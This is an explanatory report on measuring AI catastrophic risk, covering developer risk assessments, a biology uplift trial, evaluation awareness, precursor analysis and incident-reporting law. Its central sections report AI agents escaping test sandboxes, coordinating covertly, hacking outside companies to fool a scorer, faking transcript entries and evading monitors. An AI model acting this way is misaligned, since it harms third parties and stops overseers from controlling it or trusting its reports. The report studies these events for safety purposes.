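METR disclosed several limits of the exercise. Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could leave without public notice, so readers cannot tell whether another company started and dropped out. Participants could also remove confidential details, and METR noted these removals only when it considered the details highly relevant to its conclusions. To preserve its working relationships, METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Unlike in some of METR's earlier evaluations,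 the companies had no right to approve the public report. METR stood by its conclusions and called for clearer disclosure standards.

### Anthropic's reports on its own models

Anthropic publishes its own assessments of the risk that its models will take harmful actions on their own. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first as a pilot. The February 2026 report defines sabotage risk as the risk that a model's autonomous actions will contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It excludes harm in which a person's bad intentions play the central role.

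| Published | Main models | Anthropic's estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

Anthropic's February *Sabotage Risk Report* considers eight pathways to catastrophe, including escape to outside computers, a persistent rogue deployment inside the company, hidden flaws in code, and tampering with the training of later models. Its argument makes four claims and focuses on whether Opus 4.6 might have dangerous goals that it pursues consistently across many situations.

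The report first claims that Anthropic's training methods are unlikely to produce such a model. Earlier Claude models had been in wide use without showing warning signs, and Opus 4.6 resembled them. Anthropic also had a model score each training task from 0 to 100 for how strongly it might reward seeking power. No task scored above 18, though the check failed on a small minority of tasks. When researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, the results were mostly inconsistent, and the models readily confessed.

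The report next claims that Anthropic looked for dangerous goals in Opus 4.6 and found no evidence of them. The search used simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internal workings, monitoring of early use and outside tests. The report also claims that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from this kind of search, and that the model's limited ability to reason secretly and carry out long plans would make ambitious harm very difficult while safeguards were in place.

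Each claim makes up for a weakness in another. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence if a model can hide its goals, and Anthropic acknowledged that a model might decide never to risk getting caught. Anthropic considered this very unlikely in current models because it would have expected to see some clumsier failures first.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide dangerous goals, because tests had found clear misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and there might be more. METR also objected that Anthropic had very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. METR said it would have been less confident in the overall conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

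The method was meant to replace an incident history, but its reviewers relied on a short incident history from a few weeks of public use. A few weeks can reveal gross problems, but a model waiting for a better opportunity to cause harm would produce the same clean record as a safe model.

The incident record also contributed to the change in August. Anthropic raised its estimate from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. The August report divides misalignment risk into types and writes each type as a product of three factors:

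probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents

Anthropic describes most of these factors in words such as "low" or "somewhat likely". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the formula is true by definition but did not see how anyone could measure its terms. "Very low" and "low" show which way Anthropic's opinion moved, but an outsider can't convert them into a change in probability.

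Much of the August argument depends on the claim that models lack strong covert capabilities, which would let them undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Mowshowitz thought the claim was probably true for now, but he doubted that Anthropic would notice every problem, because it had missed its own models breaking into real websites during tests until events at OpenAI prompted a review.

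He also objected to using the eight pathways as a summary of all the risks. Anthropic had thought about each pathway and prepared an answer, so its success in answering them is poor evidence about dangers it had not thought of. The invoice company's managers had the same problem with their list of a dozen ways an agent could go wrong.

### A laboratory trial of a misuse risk

Developers also worry that AI could help an amateur make a biological weapon. This risk has no incident history either, but researchers can safely test part of it with a randomized trial. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use it with leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without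 the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure.

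The ratio of the completion rate with AI to the rate without it is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This null result rules out a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase, but is compatible with AI having cut the completion rate by three quarters, made no difference or more than doubled it. If the true rate without AI is 6.6 percent, the interval for the rate with AI runs from about 1.6 to 17 percent.

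The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results leaned towards a modest benefit from AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than the main measure because they designed it after seeing how few people had finished, but it uses much more of the data.

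On-screen tests gave very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biology questions and computer-based tasks as those without it. Using that ratio to predict performance in a laboratory assumes that answering questions resembles doing experiments. In the laboratory study, participants had to recognize bad advice and carry out delicate work by hand, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

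The trial gave forecasters some evidence about the probability of an outbreak, but they still had to rely on opinion to link laboratory skill to that probability. Those surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. Their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they learned the actual trial's results and saw each other's forecasts.

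The trial also tested only amateurs working alone with supplies provided. They did not have to set up a laboratory or combine the steps into a single project. A trial co-author, writing for METR (2026), noted that studying whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons would be much harder, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

### Models that recognize tests

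A model that can tell when it is in a test might behave well there and differently elsewhere. A small calculation illustrates how much this matters. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a model has dangerous goals. The available tests would expose 90 percent of dangerous models and would never accuse a harmless one. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

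(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5 percent

Now suppose that a dangerous model has an 80 percent chance of recognizing the tests and behaving well throughout. The tests would then expose only 18 percent of dangerous models, and a pass would lower the analyst's estimate only from 5 percent to 4.1 percent, even though the model's test results would look the same in both cases.

Anthropic's August report treats a model recognizing that it is being tested as only a partial problem. Mowshowitz pointed out that recognition does little damage to the tests when the model is harmless, because a harmless model has no reason to act differently. He thought it would undermine the tests far more if the model were dangerous.

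Testers have tried to make their tests more realistic. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes clues in the test environment, such as an unusual file system, from clues in the task itself. After the institute improved its test environment, models could no longer reliably tell it from real use. When asked, they could still recognize tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) by their content. A model with a reason to behave differently in such tests could therefore often do so, but the finding does not establish that models check for tests without being asked or change their behavior when they find one.

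Anthropic also varies its tests, generating new scenarios for every run and adapting them when a model does something surprising. METR expected models to recognize many of these scenarios as artificial too, and recommended a deeper study of how recognition affects behavior. Studies of a model's internal workings could help, because they do not depend entirely on the model's behavior.

Observing models during real work avoids most of the problem, which is one advantage of METR's use of actual incidents as evidence of motive. But this evidence arrives only after people have begun to rely on the model. Anthropic reduces the danger by trying new models internally first, although several of its eight pathways begin during internal use.

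### Tests that the best models exhaust

A capability test can set an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails some of the tasks. If a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, the other 60 are beyond its ability, at least with the help the testers gave it. If it completes all 100, the testers know it can do at least that much, but not how much more it can do.

Many important tests have reached that point. METR found that the most capable models in its 2026 assessment could complete almost all of its software tasks, including some that take a professional 10 or 20 hours. In biology, companies used to argue that their models scored below experts on written tests. They could no longer make that argument after OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties.

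Anthropic faced the same problem when it considered whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, which might speed up AI progress dangerously. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that the most reassuring answer employees could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who put the chance at 45 percent would therefore have given the same answer as one who put it at zero.

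Five of the 16 did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One never answered the question directly. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressured anyone, but noted that contacting only the employees with worrying answers could bias the result. Anthropic also told employees in the survey's title and opening line that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had crossed a risk threshold.

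METR found this evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field. METR's agreement with Anthropic let the company veto publication of the review. Anthropic did not use the veto and removed nothing from the review.

METR suggested asking more people, wording the questions neutrally and adding an answer option for chances below 1 percent. It also recommended tracking other signs of progress, such as how efficiently new methods use computing power. For its own assessment, METR added open-ended challenges that are much harder for models to max out, such as attacking METR's own computer systems and working out how to imitate sunlight. These take more work to judge, so testers cannot run thousands of them to calculate a precise success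 rate. By August, Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

### Results that expire

The results of even a good test apply only to the models tested. Companies released four new leading models during the eight weeks of the laboratory trial. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, some of the models their participants had used were almost a year old.

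Later work suggests that the null result may not apply to newer models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. The 2026 models they examined gave more accurate advice. This weakens one known reason for the null result, but only another trial could show whether better advice is enough to get novices through the laboratory work. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also warn biosecurity specialists against relying too heavily on people's inexperience in the laboratory.

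Evidence about a model's tendencies can become outdated in the same way. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was probably safe partly because the similar Opus 4.5 had behaved well, although METR thought the two might differ too much for this to be strongly reassuring. The next step, to Mythos Preview, was larger, and Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic gave less weight to earlier models' behavior this time. In its April assessment, Anthropic also reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors posed significant safety risks at Mythos Preview's level of ability, but it said that this standard of work would be insufficient for more capable models.

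Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, argued that the reliability of such assessments was not yet critical, because models at the level of Mythos Preview seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any case. On that view, the reassurance came mostly from a prior judgment about what such models could do. As models improve, that judgment will be less reassuring, and the reliability of the assessments will matter more.

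Evaluators mainly respond by repeating their evaluations on a schedule. METR designed its assessment of companies for regular use, regardless of when products are released. The laboratory trial's co-author proposed randomized trials about every six months, with quicker tests on each new model in between. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to creating a leading biology benchmark, but it also took four people more than a year of full-time work. Once the participants are in place, adding another AI model costs little.

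Such a schedule depends on the company being able to correct a mistake found in the next trial. A company that runs a model only on its own computers can strengthen the model's filters or withdraw the model, so a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable. The co-author warned that the plan fails when too much is at stake between trials or when a company cannot take a release back, as with a model whose weights anyone can download.

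## Near misses and the incidents of 2026

Testing a dangerous ability carries its own risks. In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI left their test environment and broke into another company's systems. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but the event may have been a near miss (or precursor), meaning it went part of the way towards a serious accident without becoming one. Near misses are usually much more common than accidents, so analysts in other industries use them to estimate the frequency of accidents that have rarely or never happened.

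### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of text by exploiting one specified flaw in a program. To see the models' full ability, the company ran them without the safeguards it uses in its public products. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

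OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident back to May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on an internal server. Two weeks later, an agent found a way onto the internet. One team at OpenAI noticed this behavior in late May, but the leaders who handled the security problem that followed did not know about the message board or understand how much it mattered. On July 4 the agents' activity overloaded the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed testing. By the end of July 8 the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

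Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13 and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95 percent of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents broke in on July 11, using leaked login credentials and previously unknown software flaws, and gained high-level access to several groups of servers the next day.

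Most of these agents had tasks that seemed impossible. No OpenAI model had solved any of 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden text without exploiting the specified flaw. However, they had read that the scoring program would check how they obtained it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

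The agents obtained some private data and credentials from Hugging Face, and copied private test data into a public dataset. From July 13 to July 19, they targeted OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an unknown AI agent had broken in. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on July 19. The company connected its own models to the attack the next day and said so publicly on July 21. It then locked away the research model and delayed some of its training. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

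### What the outside investigators could examine

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment and answered seven questions agreed in advance. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's response. It also excluded how the behavior arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which are probably the two most useful things to know when estimating future risk.

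Almost all of the data came from July 7 to July 13, so the investigators did not examine the later break-in at OpenAI's research cluster. Platformer pointed out that the public does not know what happened after the agents gained control there. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators said that any removal important to their conclusions is marked in the text.

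The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not read them all, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to do most of the reading. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also could not question the research model, which was no longer available even to OpenAI's researchers.

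About 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The detected fakes were small, obvious experiments meant to help fool the automated scorer. More careful fakes would have been harder to spot. Investigators therefore can't assume that an agent's transcript is accurate, as they usually can with a machine's log after an ordinary industrial accident.

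### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during hacking exercises. In September the company added a fourth case, from January. The same outside partner had built all the exercises. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them with it.

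| Model | What it did | How it interpreted its situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Maintained that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence to the contrary |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organizations' accounts | Decided that it was in a copy of the whole internet, and stopped when it realized its mistake |
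| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Knew that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

Anthropic first described the three original incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were attacking simulated targets. In September, it withdrew that judgment and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them.

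Anthropic had changed its mind after experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and gave it clearer evidence that it was on the real internet. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was conclusive. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. It considers the incidents serious but not a new kind of misalignment. In each case, a single copy of a model worked on its assigned task without coordinating with other agents or hiding what it did.

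Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. In Anthropic's later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. The newer models always stated first that they were in a simulation. They were right, so it is unclear whether they would act the same way on the real internet.

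### Whether the incidents count as loss of control

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, calling the July incident an "important wake-up call" about loss of control. He asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if OpenAI could not contain this one. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, objected to the word "rogue". "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. He thought the agent had simply cheated. Hobbhahn answered that the word fits behavior far outside what OpenAI intended, even if the model had no malicious goals of its own, and that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

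Both men spoke in July, before the detailed evidence came out. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions told the agents to use only the specified flaw, and the agents discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it. They recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, yet over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in, though a few refused. Woodward's claim that the agents did what they were asked fits this evidence poorly. His claim that they had no grand purpose of their own fits better, although some gave up on their own tasks to help the group.

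Cotra had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately to steal an answer key and perhaps come across each other's notes by accident. Instead, more than a thousand agents had used several unauthorized channels to organize large projects against the scoring system. Some had risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the result, and many had worked on ways to falsify records. In her personal view, the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to an AI takeover. This was a judgment about how far the agents' behavior had changed, not an estimate of the chance that a takeover would follow.

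Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, put more of the blame on the test environment. She told Booth that it was never truly sealed, because the agents could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect high-risk systems from the internet. If she is right, the escape is weaker evidence about the models' ability to defeat good security, though it still shows how they behave when security is poor.

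The definitions of loss of control also give different answers.

| Definition | Does the July event count? |
|---|---|
| European code of practice: humans cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Yes, because OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents |
| International AI Safety Report: no clear path to regaining control | No |
| Stix and colleagues: bounded or strict loss of control | No, it was a deviation |
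| NIST and its partner agencies: control incident | Almost certainly |

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* uses a scale of warning levels instead of a yes-or-no definition. The levels run from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for a fundamental compromise of control. The paper lists the July event as one "indication" of the risk.

The choice of definition affects any estimate based on counting events. For an analyst who starts with almost no information, a first event triples the estimated rate, so two such analysts who agree on the facts about July could reach estimates that differ by a factor of three if only one of them counts it as an event. The higher estimate would apply only to events like the one in July, and not to an irreversible loss of control, for which the count is still zero.

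### A comparison with METR's assessment

Two months before the attack, METR judged that agents inside the leading AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not robust ones. It expected this limit to weaken within months.

The July event was not quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI had started the agents and knew that they were running. But OpenAI did not know that hundreds of them had abandoned their separate tasks for a joint project, which was larger than the word "small" suggests. The agents also replaced their message board almost as soon as the rebuilt server was running. OpenAI had erased the old board by accident, however, so the recovery is weak evidence that agents could withstand a company that was trying to stop them. METR's view that they could not may still have been correct in July.

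METR had also found that agents were bad at tasks requiring stealth. In July, agents went unnoticed for more than a week without much stealth because OpenAI did not monitor the models' written reasoning in these tests. OpenAI later ran its current monitoring system on the records and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The researchers had improved the system using lessons from the incident, so this result probably overstates how well it would detect a different kind of attack.

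METR gathered its evidence in February and March, before the first message appeared on the server in May. The forecast was broadly correct, but METR gave it no probability, so nobody can calculate how good it was.

### Precursor analysis

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and they discovered the problem in time. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor core melted.

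In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission studies events like this through its Accident Sequence Precursor program. For each event, analysts estimate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, damaging the core. An event counts as a precursor if this conditional probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. The commission's estimate for Davis-Besse was about six in a thousand.

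A simple case with invented numbers shows how the estimate works. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply and one of its two backup generators fails to start. Past tests show that the other generator fails once in 50 attempts. If it fails, the operators have a one in 20 chance of not restoring power before the core overheats. The conditional probability of core damage is

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

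or one in a thousand. To estimate how often accidents happen, the analyst adds up the conditional probabilities p of all the events and divides by the operating time T:

accident rate ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / T

An actual accident has a conditional probability of 1, so counting accidents is a special case of the same formula.

The method could in principle apply to AI. All the numbers below are invented. Suppose five companies use capable agents for two years, a total of ten company-years, without a bounded loss of control.

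| Type of event | Number of events | Conditional probability of each | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated break-in by many agents | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Break-in by a single agent | 4 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00004 |
| Minor unauthorized action | 40 | 1 in 10 million | 0.000004 |

The contributions add up to 0.001044. Dividing by ten gives a rate of about 0.0001 per company-year, or one bounded loss of control per 9,600 company-years or so. The absence of disasters alone would give only an upper bound of 26 percent per company-year, so the near misses appear to add a great deal of information.

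However, almost all of the estimate comes from the conditional probability of the coordinated break-in. If that figure were 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 1,000, the rate would be about one in 200 company-years. A nuclear analyst can defend such a figure with records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail. An AI analyst would first have to decide which barriers stood between the July event and a disaster, and experts do not agree on what those barriers were.

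It is also hard to tell what ended the attack on Hugging Face. By the morning of July 12, many of the runs had finished, including those of the main coordinators, and the agents had found little that would help them fool the scorer. Neither was a safeguard, so an analyst who wanted to estimate the probability of a worse outcome would have to guess what the agents would have done with more time, or with a goal they could reach only by causing more damage.

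Agents also react to barriers. An agent that meets one barrier may look for a way around the next, and it can pass on what it learns to other agents. By contrast, a stuck valve doesn't make a backup generator more likely to fail unless the two share a cause. Multiplying the separate failure rates of barriers against agents could therefore make a disaster look much less likely than it is.

Anthropic tested several safeguards against its first three incidents. One set of filters would have blocked all three, and another would have blocked two. A monitor that read the models' reasoning would have caught two but missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation. Even blocking all three incidents is weak evidence of reliability, since three trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

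Unlike nuclear analysts, AI analysts can rerun part of an incident. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. When researchers restarted it from earlier points, it continued the attack in most runs, so the original stop may have been luck. With enough reruns, a company could estimate the probability that an incident gets worse at a particular step. It would still need to judge whether the model behaves the same way in a rerun, and it could not safely rerun the steps that cause real damage.

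Even a good conditional probability would apply only to similar models in similar conditions. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could drop more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models. An analyst who applied the rate from the July tests to ordinary use could overestimate the risk by a factor of 100. A more capable model could have a higher rate.

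### Incidents, hazards and missing reports

Precursor analysis also depends on a reasonably complete list of events. US nuclear plant operators must report many kinds of faults to the regulator, including ones that did no harm. Organizations have only recently agreed on what belongs on such a list for AI.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, defined AI incidents and AI hazards in May 2024. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, human or legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. When the invoice company's system directs a payment to the wrong account, the event is an incident if the money is sent and a hazard if a clerk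 stops it first.

The same event can be both an incident and a hazard. The attack on Hugging Face was an incident because it harmed a company, and arguably also a hazard with respect to something far worse. A useful record of irreversible loss of control could contain only hazards. The number of hazards recorded depends on what the record keeper finds plausible, and the OECD did not set a minimum probability.

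Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor rely heavily on news reports. They tend to miss events that nobody noticed or that companies did not disclose, and more entries may mean only that journalists have become more interested. The databases are useful for learning what can go wrong, but much less useful for calculating how often it does.

The incidents of 2026 show how large the gaps can be. An OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Mission Local reported that Reuters had connected OpenAI to a previously undisclosed case in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented 44 incidents when it called for systematic tracking after the July attack. In those incidents, agents from major developers had acted against users' intentions,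 escaped test environments or faked results.

Anthropic's search also shows how much the count depends on where people look. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed the January incident, which staff discovered in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Dating the incidents by disclosure would show a sudden rise in the summer, although at least one had happened half a year earlier.

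The rate is no easier to determine. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in about 120 million. In much of the larger scan, the model had neither a hacking task nor internet access, so most of the material offered no real opportunity for a break-in. The best denominator would be the number of hacking exercises with an open internet connection, but Anthropic learned of such exercises only because something had gone wrong.

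Even when an incident is recorded, the record may be wrong in important ways. In July, news reports described an attempt to steal test answers. By the end of August, investigators had found hundreds of agents and a different motive. Anthropic took about six weeks to change its explanation of its own incidents. A database that never revises its entries would still contain the original accounts.

Some cases are also hard to classify. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during a test. The model exceeded its instructions, but it did not escape, because the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

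### Reporting duties in California and New York

Laws can fill some of these gaps by requiring companies to report incidents, as California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 do for the most advanced models. Booth wrote that OpenAI was not obliged to report the July event because the California and New York laws require disclosure only if an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage to property. The conclusion about OpenAI is probably right, but the laws are more complicated than Booth's description.

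The California law, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

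- **Access to model weights:** someone accesses, changes or removes the weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophic harm:** a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion belong here.
- **Loss of control:** a loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Behavior in an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

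The July event falls outside the catastrophic harm and loss of control clauses because nobody has reported an injury and the known damage was far below $1 billion. But the loss of control clause has a much lower threshold than Booth's summary suggests, since an injury to one person would be enough. The law does not define loss of control, so a company and the state could still disagree about whether it had happened.

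The deception clause requires no injury or damage. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined its conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found each uncertain. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exception for evaluations probably did not apply. The requirement of increased catastrophic risk seemed the hardest to meet because the harm was so limited.

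The evidence published in August strengthens the case for reporting. Agents had falsified records of their own actions, and OpenAI described the event as a warning that current models could cause loss-of-control incidents. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which may or may not count as part of a developer's "controls or monitoring". They bypassed OpenAI's actual controls mainly by exploiting software flaws, which is not obviously deception.

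California's emergency office took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said at an August 10 hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The reports on the falsified records came out 16 days after the hearing. The state's attorney general has opened an investigation into the hack.

No duty to report could have applied in New York in July, because the RAISE Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act will give companies 72 hours to disclose an incident, compared with California's 15 days. Arnold and Llerena note that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so a similar event in 2027 would raise the same doubts under New York's law.

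Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the act, said the version the legislature originally passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack. That version also covered models that acted autonomously without a user's request and critical failures of technical controls, and both descriptions fit the July event well. But OpenAI would have had to report the event only if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so Bores's claim is plausible but not certain.

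A broader duty might not have made much difference to this disclosure, though a legal duty matters more when a company would rather stay silent. OpenAI went public the day after it connected its models to the attack, well within either deadline. It eventually published far more than the California report requires, which is only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

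The greater problem for measurement is that most of the reportable categories require harm. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". This spares companies from reporting minor problems, but it also excludes many of the near misses that a precursor analysis would need. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law.

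From 2027, California's emergency office must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. If the office keeps its current interpretation, the first summary will not include the attack on Hugging Face.

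## Expert estimates and forecasts

To learn from a near miss, an analyst needs to know how likely it was to become a disaster, just as a developer interpreting a test score needs to know how likely an AI's escape would be to cause one. When these probabilities can't be estimated from data, analysts usually ask experts. Experts tend to be overconfident, to influence one another and to interpret the same question differently, so researchers have developed formal procedures to limit these errors.

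### How structured expert elicitation works

Suppose the invoice company's managers want to know how likely their cost-cutting agent is to lose the company more than $1 million next year. They could use structured expert elicitation, which follows a fixed procedure. If they only asked the engineer who installed the agent, they would get one person's opinion, and that person may want to keep the agent.

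The managers begin by choosing people who know different things, such as the engineer, an auditor, a fraud investigator, a security researcher and someone from another company that uses the same agent. A varied group is less likely to share a blind spot. The managers also have to word the question so that everyone answers the same one. If they don't specify whether money the company later recovers counts as lost, two experts who agree about the agent will give different numbers.

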